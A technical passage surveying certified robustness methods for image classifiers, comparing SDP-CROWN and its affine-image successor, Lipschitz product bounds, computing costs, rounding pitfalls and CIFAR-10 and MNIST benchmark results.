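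Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that can represent how neurons vary together, but there is a shorter derivation. Inside the ball, $\frac\lambda2(\|z-\hat z\|_2^2-\rho^2)$ is never positive, so adding it to $c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-g\cdot z$ can't increase the total. The lowest value of the total over all $z$, inside the ball or not, is therefore a valid offset. Without the restriction to the ball, the problem splits into a single-variable problem for each neuron. Each is quadratic on either side of zero, and adding up their minima gives the formula. In effect, $\lambda$ penalises moving away from the centre. All the neurons share the total distance $\rho$, whereas in a box each neuron can move the full distance on its own.

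The gain is easiest to see when the ball is centred at zero. Then $\phi$ doesn't depend on $\lambda$, and for the slopes that alpha-CROWN uses it contains just the negative entries of $g$. The two offsets are

$$\text{alpha-CROWN: } -\rho\,\|\min\{g,0\}\|_1,\qquad \text{SDP-CROWN: } -\rho\,\|\min\{g,0\}\|_2 .$$

The sum of the absolute values (the l1 norm) is at most $\sqrt n$ times the Euclidean length, with equality when all $n$ entries are equal and negative. If only one entry is negative, the offsets are the same. Chiu and colleagues also prove that, for a ball centred at zero, no higher offset is valid with the same slope. They write in one passage that the improvement is at least a factor of $\sqrt n$, but their proof shows that it is at most $\sqrt n$.

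In the 100-input example, where every slope is −1/2, SDP-CROWN raises the offset from −50 to −5 and the bound from −55 to −10, which is the true minimum. It is also exact on the small network that computes $-|x_1-x_2|$ near its centre. Its bound there is −1.41, compared with −2 from linear bounds and −2.83 from the product bound.

### The product bound also misses robust images

The table gives the 2025 paper's results for the nine networks trained to have a small product of norms. The last column is the increase over the product bound, as a share of the gap between that bound and the attack ceiling.

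| Network | Product bound | SDP-CROWN | Attack ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 29% | 32.5% | 54% | 14% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 57% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 77% | 79.5% | 84% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 39% | 49% | 55.5% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 36.5% | 42.5% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 33% | 43.5% | 52.5% | 54% |
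| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 39.5% | 46% | 50.5% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% | 64% |

SDP-CROWN certifies more images than the product bound on every network, and on the six CIFAR-10 networks it closes more than half of the gap. The product bound fails to certify many provably robust images, even though these networks suit it. On ConvLarge, for example, SDP-CROWN certifies 63.5% of the images, compared with 47.5% for the product bound and 2.5% for alpha-CROWN.

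A tighter global Lipschitz constant wouldn't have achieved this, since LipSDP added at most two points where it could run. SDP-CROWN uses norms only to limit how far each layer's values can move, and takes its slopes from the ranges around the particular image.

The MNIST MLP is again an exception. Beta-CROWN certifies 36% there by splitting neurons, which SDP-CROWN doesn't do.

### On standard networks the balls grow too large

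SDP-CROWN needs balls small enough to rule out part of the box. For the small-constant version of CNN-A, the product of norms is 0.99, so at the test radius the ball around the output scores has radius 0.09. For the attack-trained network Adv, which has the same layer sizes, the product is 632 and the ball around the output scores has radius 79.

To limit this problem, Chiu and colleagues proposed two extensions in 2025. The first replaces each ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which fits better if some neurons vary much more than others. The second adds the box formed by the neurons' ranges as a constraint, so the offset only has to hold where the ellipsoid and the box overlap.

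The 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues tests SDP-CROWN with range constraints on the five standard networks, where the method certifies between 9% and 42% of the images. It certifies far more than alpha-CROWN on all five, probably because the set at the first hidden layer has grown by only one layer's norm and is still useful. But every result is at least 38 points below the attack ceiling, and on the Adv network beta-CROWN certifies more images (12.5% compared with 9%).

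The 2026 paper separates two causes of loose bounds. Geometric loss occurs when the set the verifier uses for a layer is larger than the set of values the layer can reach. Functional loss occurs when the method can't produce the best linear function for the set it uses. Alpha-CROWN has no functional loss for a single layer, because its lines are the best possible over a box. However, the box can cause a large geometric loss. SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss but adds some functional loss when its ball isn't centred at zero. The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, reduces both losses.

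### Keeping the affine image

A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted relative to the coordinate axes. Boxes, balls and axis-parallel ellipsoids can't represent the tilt, so each has to include extra space. Affine-image SDP-CROWN instead describes the layer's inputs as the affine image $z=Wx+b$, with $x$ in the set carried over from the previous layer. This step adds no geometric loss, though any loss from earlier layers remains.

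A two-neuron layer from the 2025 paper shows the difference. Its weight matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and its inputs range over the disc of radius 1 around zero. Suppose the verifier needs a linear function below $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ and uses slope −1/2 for both neurons. The table gives hand-calculated areas and offsets for each way of enclosing the layer's values.

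| Set used for the layer | Area relative to the true set | Best offset for these slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2.62 | −1.14 |
| Box | 1.42 | −1.14 |
| Axis-parallel ellipsoid | 1.62 | −1.04 |
| Affine image | 1 | −1 |

With only two neurons, the offsets differ slightly, but they can differ much more in a layer with thousands of neurons or with very uneven stretching. The paper's measurements for this example don't match the printed matrix. They give the ellipsoid a half-length of 0.55 along the first axis, but the true set extends to 0.71 in that direction.

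Using the affine image requires changing the price $\lambda$. SDP-CROWN charges every neuron in a layer the same price for moving away from the centre. The new method gives each neuron $j$ its own price $\lambda_j$, so the total charge is $\frac12\sum_j\lambda_j(z_j-\hat z_j)^2$. To keep the offset valid, the verifier must subtract the largest charge that any reachable $z$ could incur. If $x$ lies in an ellipsoid with half-lengths $d$, this largest charge is half the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

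$$M=\mathrm{diag}(d)\,W^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(d).$$

If $\sigma$ is any upper limit on this eigenvalue, the offset is

$$h=-\frac12\left(\sigma+\sum_j\Bigl(\frac{\phi_j^2}{\lambda_j}-\lambda_j\hat z_j^2\Bigr)\right),$$

where $\phi_j$ is defined as before but uses $\lambda_j$. The full theorem has further terms for the ranges and for an axis-parallel ellipsoid around the layer's own values. Setting all the prices equal and using the layer's spectral norm to limit the eigenvalue gives SDP-CROWN's formula again.

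The prices have to be optimised together with $\sigma$, and requiring $\sigma$ to be at least the largest eigenvalue is a constraint on a large, dense matrix. Enforcing it exactly would mean solving a big semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler condition that is sufficient but stricter than necessary, called scaled diagonal dominance. For any positive numbers $l_1,\dots,l_n$, the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is at most

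$$\max_i\Bigl(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}|\Bigr).$$

The verifier can compute this quickly from the entries of the matrix and can also optimise the numbers $l_i$. In the two-neuron example, the multipliers 1 and 1/3 make $M$ diagonal, with entries 1 and 1/3. The condition then gives the largest eigenvalue exactly, and the offset is −1. For larger matrices, the condition can overestimate the largest eigenvalue because it ignores the signs of the entries and so misses any cancellation between them.

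Convolutional layers suit this condition. Each neuron depends on a small window of the input, so two inputs can have a nonzero entry in $M$ only if some window contains both. In the first layer of the smaller MNIST convolutional networks, the windows are 4 by 4 pixels, so each pixel can interact with at most a 7-by-7 patch, or 49 of the image's 784 pixels including itself. The remaining entries are zero and add nothing to the sum.

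### Free slopes

SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from alpha-CROWN, which selects them for a box. These slopes may be poor for a ball, even with the best possible offset. With centre $(-1,\dots,-1)$ and radius 11/9, for example, the 100-input network has a true minimum of −0.22, while the product bound and the linear bound are both −12.2. SDP-CROWN raises the bound to −2.22. It can't do better with the inherited slope of −1/11 per neuron, because one point in the ball attains its offset. With slope 0, the same formula gives −0.37.

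An inherited slope can make SDP-CROWN's bound looser than the product bound. This happens, for example, if the radius is 1 and the centre has 50 coordinates equal to 0 and 50 equal to 1. The true minimum and the product bound are then both 10 below the value at the centre, while SDP-CROWN's bound is 11.4 below it and alpha-CROWN's is 32.9 below it.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN optimises the slopes freely, so if it also has the spectral-norm balls, its best bound is never worse than the product bound. Setting the slope to zero at the last hidden layer leaves only the offset. With $\lambda=\|c\|_2/\rho$, where $c$ is the difference between the two rows of the last weight matrix, this offset is at least as high as the product bound on the margin. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes and values of $\lambda$, but a verifier can start from these ones.

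Chiu and colleagues measured the effect of free slopes separately by computing average margin bounds for 20 images with nine rival classes each. On standard networks, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, adding the affine image tightened them further, and optimising $l_i$ gave the tightest bounds. On small-constant networks, the three variants gave almost identical bounds. The spectral-norm balls are already nearly tight there, so Chiu and colleagues used them without the affine image to measure certified accuracy on the nine networks. The new method's certified accuracy was still 2 to 11.5 percentage points higher than SDP-CROWN's, so this gain is due to the free slopes and perhaps to the added range constraints.

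### Results with branch and bound

The new bounds can also replace the usual linear bounds inside beta-CROWN's branch and bound. Each subproblem starts from the slopes and Lagrange multipliers of its parent, so it needs only a few optimisation steps. The multipliers and scaling factors in the affine-image term stay fixed at their values from before the first split, because recomputing that term for each subproblem would take too long.

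With branch and bound, certified accuracy on the nine small-constant networks is 0 to 2 percentage points below accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. On MNIST ConvSmall, both figures are 84.5%, so this is the network's robust accuracy on the tested images if the proofs and the code are correct. On the MLP, the new method certifies 49.5%, compared with 44% without branch and bound and 39% for beta-CROWN in the same experiments.

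The table gives the results for the five standard networks.

| Network | Radius | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound | Attack ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, trained on attacked images | 0.25 | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv | 32/255 | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
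| CIFAR-10, Adv4 | 32/255 | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Even without splitting, the new method certifies more images on each of these networks than beta-CROWN does with splitting. The difference is largest on the MNIST network trained on attacked images, where the new method proves 96.5% of the images robust and beta-CROWN proves only 2.5%. Beta-CROWN's low figure is therefore not evidence that the network is fragile. On the other four networks, certified accuracy is still 11 to 14.5 points below the ceiling. It isn't clear how much of this gap is due to a loose bound and how much to harmful perturbations that the attack missed.

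In these experiments, the affine-image constraint applied only to the first layer of the standard networks. The theory allows it at every layer, so using it in more layers might improve the results further. Later layers would still inherit errors from earlier ones, however, and using the constraint everywhere would take more computation.

These results also show that much of the apparent benefit of small-constant training on CNN-A was due to the verifier. With the pure certificates, 39% of images were certified for the small-constant network at radius 24/255, compared with 12.5% for Adv at 32/255. With affine-image SDP-CROWN and branch and bound, the figures are 54% and 49%. A certificate at 32/255 also holds at 24/255, so at the smaller radius Adv is at most five points behind and might be ahead. Adv also classifies 70.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 62% for the small-constant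 network. However, the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and different groups trained them.

All the accuracy results for SDP-CROWN and its successor come from the group that developed them. The 2026 paper reran SDP-CROWN on the nine networks, and its results matched those from 2025 on eight and were half a point lower on ConvDeep. This suggests that the code is stable, but the rerun isn't an independent replication.

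Affine-image SDP-CROWN currently supports only ReLU networks, so it can't certify Lipschitz-constrained networks with MinMax activations. Chiu and colleagues extend the theorem to other norms, including l-infinity, but their experiments cover only l2. The new method probably tightens bounds less under l-infinity perturbations, because the input set is already a box.

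## What each certificate costs to compute

Most of the work behind a Lipschitz certificate happens once per network, whereas linear bound propagation starts again for every image and every radius. On CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, the largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested in 2025, computing the product bound took 1.2 seconds in total, while alpha-CROWN took 47 seconds per image. These times exclude other work behind a Lipschitz certificate, namely training a network with a small constant and proving that the computed norms aren't too low.

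### Operations and memory

Consider a fully connected network with $N$ linear layers, $K$ classes, and $n$ neurons in the input and in every hidden layer. The counts below are hand calculations that keep only the largest terms. A forward pass takes about $(N-1)n^2$ multiplications.

For the product bound, a program usually estimates each spectral norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result, and repeats. Each step takes $2n^2$ multiplications per layer. The program also computes the length of the row difference for every pair of classes, or 45 lengths for ten classes. It stores these numbers, and each new image then needs one forward pass, $K-1$ subtractions and $K-1$ divisions.

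Linear bound propagation needs ranges for every hidden neuron. For layer $k$, back-substitution starts with an $n\times n$ matrix that holds one row of coefficients per neuron. It scales the columns by the slopes of the bounding lines, multiplies by the previous layer's weight matrix, and continues to the input. That takes $k-1$ matrix products of $n^3$ multiplications each. CROWN's lower and upper lines have different slopes, so it does this twice, and the total is

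$$2n^3\sum_{k=2}^{N-1}(k-1)=(N-1)(N-2)\,n^3 .$$

This equals $(N-2)n$ forward passes. Fast-Lin needs half as many multiplications because its parallel lines give the same coefficients for the upper and lower bounds. The table gives the counts for six layers of width 1,000 and ten classes.

| Calculation | Multiplications | Equivalent forward passes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 100 steps | $10^9$ | 200 | Once per network |
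| Lipschitz certificate | $5\times10^6$ | 1 | Per image |
| CROWN with interval ranges | $5.5\times10^7$ | 11 | Per image and radius |
| Full CROWN | $2\times10^{10}$ | 4,000 | Per image and radius |
| alpha-CROWN, 300 steps, all ranges recomputed | $6\times10^{12}$ | 1.2 million | Per image and radius |

The last row doesn't include the gradients, which would multiply the count by a small factor. Nearly all of CROWN's computation goes into the hidden ranges. If those ranges come from intervals instead, back-substitution starts only from the nine margins rather than from thousands of neurons. A verifier can also skip any neuron that interval bounds already prove stable. Searching for the largest certified radius multiplies the computation again, because narrowing the radius down to one part in a thousand takes about ten tests.

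CROWN's memory use grows with the size of its coefficient matrices. In ConvLarge, the first hidden layer has 32,768 neurons and the third has 16,384, so a full matrix between them has 537 million entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 2.1 GB, and CROWN needs two of them. The network's weights take up 10 MB. Each neuron in the third layer depends only on an 8-by-8 window of the first layer's 32-by-32 grid, so storing just the windows reduces the matrix to a sixteenth of its size. This doesn't help at the fully connected layers, where every neuron depends on the whole image. A verifier can also process a few neurons at a time, which saves memory but takes longer. Optimising the slopes takes more memory, because computing gradients requires keeping the intermediate matrices.

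### Measured times

Chiu and colleagues ran the 2025 comparison on a single V100 graphics card. The table gives the total time for the two Lipschitz bounds and the average time per image for the other methods. LipSDP's times are for the most precise setting that finished, and a dash means that no setting finished.

| Network | Product bound, once | LipSDP, once | alpha-CROWN, per image | SDP-CROWN, per image | beta-CROWN, per image |
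|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 0.02 s | 62 s | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 302 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.1 s | 0.9 h | 17 s | 12 s | 257 s |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 1 s | – | 66 s | 88 s | 307 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 0.2 s | 1.7 h | 3.8 s | 12 s | 201 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 0.3 s | – | 8.7 s | 16 s | 193 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 0.2 s | 1 h | 5.8 s | 10 s | 63 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 0.2 s | 1.2 h | 4.4 s | 9 s | 146 s |
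| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 0.3 s | 1.9 h | 9.2 s | 25 s | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 1.2 s | – | 47 s | 73 s | 289 s |

At these averages, certifying 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge would take 5.4 days with alpha-CROWN, 8.4 days with SDP-CROWN and 33 days with beta-CROWN. The product bound would take 1.2 seconds plus 10,000 forward passes, which would take 20 seconds even at a slow 500 images per second. On the MLP, which has only 200 hidden neurons, alpha-CROWN would take 3.3 hours.

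LipSDP's long runtime in the table doesn't grow with the number of images. On ConvDeep, it took 1.9 hours, or 0.7 seconds per image over 10,000 images, compared with 9.2 seconds per image for alpha-CROWN. Its main limitation is that it didn't finish on the larger networks. The slowest methods solve an optimisation problem for each image. The full linear program took between 75 seconds and 0.6 hours per image on the three networks where it could run. The semidefinite verifier BM-Full took 0.3 hours per image on the MLP, or 125 days for 10,000 images.

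In Chiu and colleagues' measurements, SDP-CROWN took 1.3 to 3.2 times as long as alpha-CROWN on eight of the nine networks and was faster on the ninth, MNIST ConvSmall, though they describe its overhead as negligible.

Beta-CROWN's average times depend mainly on the time limit, most clearly in the 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues. The limit there was 150 seconds per image, and most of the averages are close to 150 seconds multiplied by the share of attack-surviving images that beta-CROWN failed to certify. On CNN-B it failed on 95% of them, which predicts an average of 142.4 seconds, and the reported average is 142.7. The images that beta-CROWN can certify therefore usually take little time, and a longer limit mostly adds time spent on failures. Not all the 2025 averages fit this pattern. The MLP's is 302 seconds, even though beta-CROWN certified two thirds of the images that survived the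 attack.

The 2026 times come from a server with four RTX 4090 cards, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. On that server, a tighter bound often saved time because fewer images needed a long search. Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound took 2 to 14 seconds per image on the nine small-constant networks and 7 to 49 seconds on the five standard ones, and it was faster than beta-CROWN on all fourteen. But the affine-image constraint itself adds computing time. Without branch and bound, affine-image SDP-CROWN took 21 to 25 seconds on the three standard CIFAR-10 networks, about three times as long as the original SDP-CROWN.

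### Training and caching

A certificate that takes one forward pass to compute is useful only on a network with a small Lipschitz constant, and producing such a network takes extra computation. The networks in the 2025 comparison, for example, each needed two rounds of training. Many Lipschitz-constrained networks instead use layers whose constant can't exceed 1, whatever values their parameters take. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) measured the time and memory that seven such layers need on an A100 graphics card, in networks with 1.5 to 100 million parameters.

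Most of these layers have to convert their parameters into valid weights at every training step. LOT makes a convolution orthogonal by running ten steps of Newton's method on its Fourier transform. Prach and colleagues calculate that the conversion takes $4ct/(bk^2)$ times as many operations as the convolution, for $c$ channels, $t$ Newton steps, batches of $b$ images and a $k\times k$ kernel. With 128 channels, ten steps, 256 images and a 3-by-3 kernel, the ratio is 2.2. Larger batches reduce it, because the conversion happens once per batch. LOT also uses so much memory that the largest model didn't fit on an 80 GB card.

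Some other layers train faster. CPL applies two convolutions and was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolutional layer, because a graphics card runs much of the work in parallel. SOC applies five and was about three times slower. AOL, which only rescales its weights, took about as long as an ordinary layer in small models but longer in large ones. Cayley and BCOP, like LOT, took much longer per epoch than the rest.

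Once training ends, the weights no longer change, so a program can convert them once and cache the result. AOL and BCOP then run exactly as fast as ordinary convolutions. Caching doesn't help SOC as much, because most of its extra work is on the image and not on the weights. SOC computes the exponential of a convolution, using the series

$$x+L\star x+\frac{L\star L\star x}{2!}+\cdots$$

where $L$ is the kernel and $\star$ denotes convolution. It keeps five terms in training and twelve in use, so every layer has to convolve each new image repeatedly. Certification still needs only one forward pass through such a network, but the pass itself is several times as expensive. Cayley and LOT have a different drawback in use. They keep their weights in Fourier form, whose size grows with the image instead of the kernel, so they need more memory than the others.

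Alpha-CROWN, one of the slower linear bound methods, takes 1.2 seconds per image on the MLP. Running it on all 60,000 MNIST training images for 100 epochs would take 83 days, so training methods use faster forms of bound propagation, such as intervals. The product bound's norms are the same for every image in a batch, so they only need to be computed once per batch.

### Norms that are provably high enough

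Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, because its estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular vector, and the norm is the largest such factor over all vectors. If a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.99, and the starting vector has equal components along the two corresponding directions, the estimate after ten steps is 0.996. With eight such layers, the product of the estimates is about 3% too low, so the certified radius is about 3% too large. If the starting vector has no component along the top direction, power iteration in exact arithmetic does not converge to the norm.

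The same problem can affect layers that should have constant 1 by construction. CPL computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, and it estimates the norm by power iteration. An estimate of 0.996 in place of 1 allows the layer to stretch a change by a factor of 1.016. SOC's truncated series also breaks exact orthogonality, but with twelve terms the error is only about two parts in a billion per layer. AOL doesn't need an estimate, because its rescaling comes with a proof that the spectral norm is at most 1.

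A sound upper bound exists for any weight matrix. If $M=W^{\mathsf T}W$ and $p$ is a positive whole number, then

$$\|W\|_2\;\le\;\Bigl(\max_i\sum_j |(M^p)_{ij}|\Bigr)^{1/(2p)} ,$$

and the right-hand side is too large by a factor of at most $n^{1/(4p)}$. Squaring $M$ ten times gives $p=1{,}024$, which brings the bound within 0.2% of the true norm for a layer of width 1,000. For the five hidden layers in the earlier example, this takes $5.5\times10^{10}$ multiplications, less than three runs of full CROWN on one image. A proven norm therefore adds little to the cost if the network has to certify many images. The full matrix of a large convolutional layer is more expensive to square, so these layers need a method that exploits their structure.

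### Rounding and errors in the code

Both kinds of certificate are proofs about real numbers, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding can invalidate certificates in practice, using attacks that search for adversarial examples inside a certified radius. When the perturbation's length was computed with rounding, the attacks succeeded on over half of the random linear classifiers tested and in 15% of attempts against an MNIST neural network. They succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when the exact length also had to be within the radius. One of the radii attacked came from a 2021 verifier by Wang and colleagues, who introduced beta-CROWN, so the problem isn't limited to Lipschitz certificates. As a defence, the paper proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which replaces each computed number with a range that is certain to contain the exact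 value.

Linear bound propagation involves thousands of times more arithmetic per image than a Lipschitz certificate, so rounding must be controlled in many more places. It also takes more code, which makes programming errors harder to rule out. Tobler, Syeda and Murray, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, note that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They consider this prohibitive for many methods that analyse each input separately. They formally verified a program for the Lipschitz certificate using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program computes sound bounds once for a fully connected ReLU network, then checks each vector of scores against them without the image. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, although they acknowledge that some floating-point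 issues remain.

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had released for their Lipschitz certificate. The most serious affects networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged, but the code computed far too small a Lipschitz constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at l2 radius 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified.

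A second bug made the code certify, at every radius, any image whose class scores were all equal. The third was a rounding error that made the code compute a constant of zero for extremely small weights. The first and third bugs matter mainly if someone deliberately prepares a network to exploit them, so they don't imply that the published accuracies are wrong, but they do matter to anyone who relies on the code to check a network downloaded from a stranger. In the MNIST test, comparing the certified accuracy with the attack ceiling would have exposed the error immediately.

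### When the cost gap matters

The difference in computing time is decisive when a system has to certify each prediction as it makes it. A camera that delivers 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. Alpha-CROWN's shortest average time in the 2025 comparison is 36 times as long, on a network too small for most camera tasks. Brau and colleagues conclude that exact verification is unsuitable for real-time use and that relaxed verifiers aren't yet fast enough. CROWN with interval ranges, one of the least demanding forms of linear bound propagation, might be fast enough, since it needs about as much computation as 11 forward passes in the earlier example. However, its bounds are often useless unless the network was trained for them.

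Linear bound propagation also needs more memory as networks grow. The networks that Chiu and colleagues tested take images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet networks usually work at 224 by 224, and a typical first layer with 64 channels on a 112-by-112 grid has 802,816 neurons. A full coefficient matrix between two layers of that size would fill 2.6 terabytes. Storing only the coefficients for the inputs each neuron depends on saves memory in the early layers, but in later layers each neuron depends on much of the image. Power iteration for a Lipschitz certificate needs only two convolutions per step, so its computation grows at about the same rate as the computation for a forward pass.

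The difference in computing time matters much less for a one-off audit. Each image can be certified independently, so 100 graphics cards could finish beta-CROWN's 33 days of work in eight hours. An auditor also may not need all 10,000 images. SDP-CROWN could test 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge in 20 hours on one card, giving a certified accuracy with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

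An auditor can also run the methods from fastest to slowest. On that network, the product bound certifies 47.5% of the images, and another 27.5% are either misclassified or successfully attacked. Only the remaining 25% need SDP-CROWN, so its running time for 10,000 images falls from 8.4 days to 2.1 days.

An auditor checking a standard network that no one can retrain can't rely on the fast product bound and needs a slower method. Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound averages 49 seconds per image at its slowest, so 10,000 images would take 5.7 days.

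## Certified accuracy on image benchmarks under Euclidean perturbations

Benchmark tables compare whole methods, because each research group trains and certifies its own network. The networks differ in size, training data and tuning, as well as in the bound used to certify them. The tables therefore show which method has proved the most images robust, but not which bound is tighter on a given network.

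Lipschitz methods overtook linear bound propagation under l2 perturbations in 2019. On the usual test, CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, they certified about 58% of the images, compared with 52% for the best network trained with linear bounds. By 2026, Lipschitz-constrained networks had reached 73%, or 82% with computer-generated training images.

An l2 radius of 36/255 is small. A perturbation of that size can change one pixel value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each. If a network's score vector has Lipschitz constant 1, a margin above $\sqrt2\times36/255\approx0.20$ certifies the prediction at this radius. The other common radii, 72/255 and 108/255, require two and three times that margin.

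### The change of lead in 2019

In 2018, Wong and colleagues extended Wong and Kolter's linear-bound training to larger networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training, from the same year, had a certified accuracy almost 13 percentage points lower. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at radius 36/255.

| Method | Year | Basis of the certificate | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
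|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training | 2018 | Product of norms | 63.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 |
| Wong et al., convolutional | 2018 | Linear bounds | 60.1 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| Wong et al., residual | 2018 | Linear bounds | 61.2 | – | 52.0 |
| BCOP | 2019 | Orthogonal layers | 72.2 | 64.1 | 58.3 |
| Box constraint propagation | 2020 | Balls and boxes | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| GloRo | 2021 | Product of norms | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
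| Cayley | 2021 | Orthogonal layers | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 |

The BCOP and Cayley figures come from the papers that introduced those methods. Leino and colleagues introduced GloRo and also compiled the figures for the other methods, except for Wong and colleagues' residual network.

Lipschitz methods moved ahead with BCOP, which Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. The simplest way to limit a layer's Lipschitz constant is to divide its weights by their spectral norm. This limits the largest singular value to 1 but lets the others shrink. When Li and colleagues trained such networks, many singular values fell close to zero, so the layers suppressed most directions of their input. BCOP avoids this by using orthogonal convolutions, whose singular values are all 1. It builds each convolution from small orthogonal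 pieces, so the layer stays orthogonal whatever values its parameters take during training.

With the same architecture and the same kind of certificate, dividing by the norm gave 67.5% clean and 53.6% certified accuracy, while BCOP gave 72.2% and 58.3%. BCOP also beat the best network from Wong and colleagues, a residual network, by 6.3 points in certified accuracy and 11 in clean accuracy. A larger network doesn't explain this lead over linear bounds, because the BCOP network's layout followed one that Wong and colleagues had used.

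Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, found another way to build orthogonal convolutions. If a matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^{\mathsf T}=-A$, then

$$(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$$

is orthogonal. For a 2-by-2 matrix with entries $a$ and $-a$ off the diagonal, the result is a rotation by twice the arctangent of $a$. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, so the layer applies the formula to each of these matrices.

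Averaged over five training runs, Cayley layers certified 59.2% of the images, compared with 58.3% for BCOP as retrained by Trockman and Kolter. Trockman and Kolter count a method as better only if it improves both clean and certified accuracy, because a designer can usually trade one for the other. For example, when they lowered the limit on their network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 0.85, certified accuracy rose to 60.0% and clean accuracy fell to 74.4%. By this rule, BCOP clearly beat both of Wong and colleagues' networks, but neither GloRo nor Cayley beat the other.

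Wong and colleagues' convolutional network has 56.2% accuracy under attack, which is the most that any verifier could certify for it. BCOP, GloRo and Cayley all certify more than that, so a better verifier could not have reversed the result. Linear-bound training had therefore produced a less robust network as well as a looser proof. Training against a loose bound probably flattened the network more than the radius required, which is the explanation Huang and colleagues gave for loose Lipschitz bounds.

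### How much of the lead comes from the activation

The networks trained by Wong and colleagues use ReLU, whereas GloRo's best networks use MinMax, which sorts pairs of neurons. Leino and colleagues also trained GloRo networks with ReLU, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the activation function from that of the method. The table gives certified accuracies in percent. For GloRo with ReLU, it uses the better of two training losses.

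| Data set | Radius | Wong et al. | Box constraint propagation | GloRo, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.0 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | – | 20.1 | 15.6 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, GloRo with ReLU only ties the other two methods, so essentially all of its lead in certified accuracy comes from the change of activation. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with their local Lipschitz bounds, certifying 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with MinMax. GloRo with ReLU still has higher clean accuracy than Wong and colleagues' network, at 67.9% against 60.1%.

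Leino and colleagues report that on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, GloRo with ReLU has a certified accuracy 4.5 points lower than box constraint propagation, the hybrid method of Lee and colleagues. This result contradicts the same paper's claim that GloRo matches or outperforms the older methods even with ReLU.

Using MinMax with a Lipschitz certificate is fair in a comparison of whole methods. The certificate works with any activation whose Lipschitz constant is known, so a designer can switch to MinMax without changing it. Wong and colleagues' method and box constraint propagation were both derived for ReLU and would need substantial changes to use MinMax. But because the activations differ, the seven-point gap on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence that Lipschitz bounds are tighter.

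The MNIST results give better evidence about the bounds, because GloRo keeps part of its lead when it uses ReLU, and that lead grows with the radius. GloRo with ReLU beats the method of Wong and colleagues by 0.6 points at radius 0.3 and by 7.4 points at 1.58. This fits the theory that linear bounds loosen faster as more neurons become unstable. However, the architectures differ between the two radii, and training differs between the two methods.

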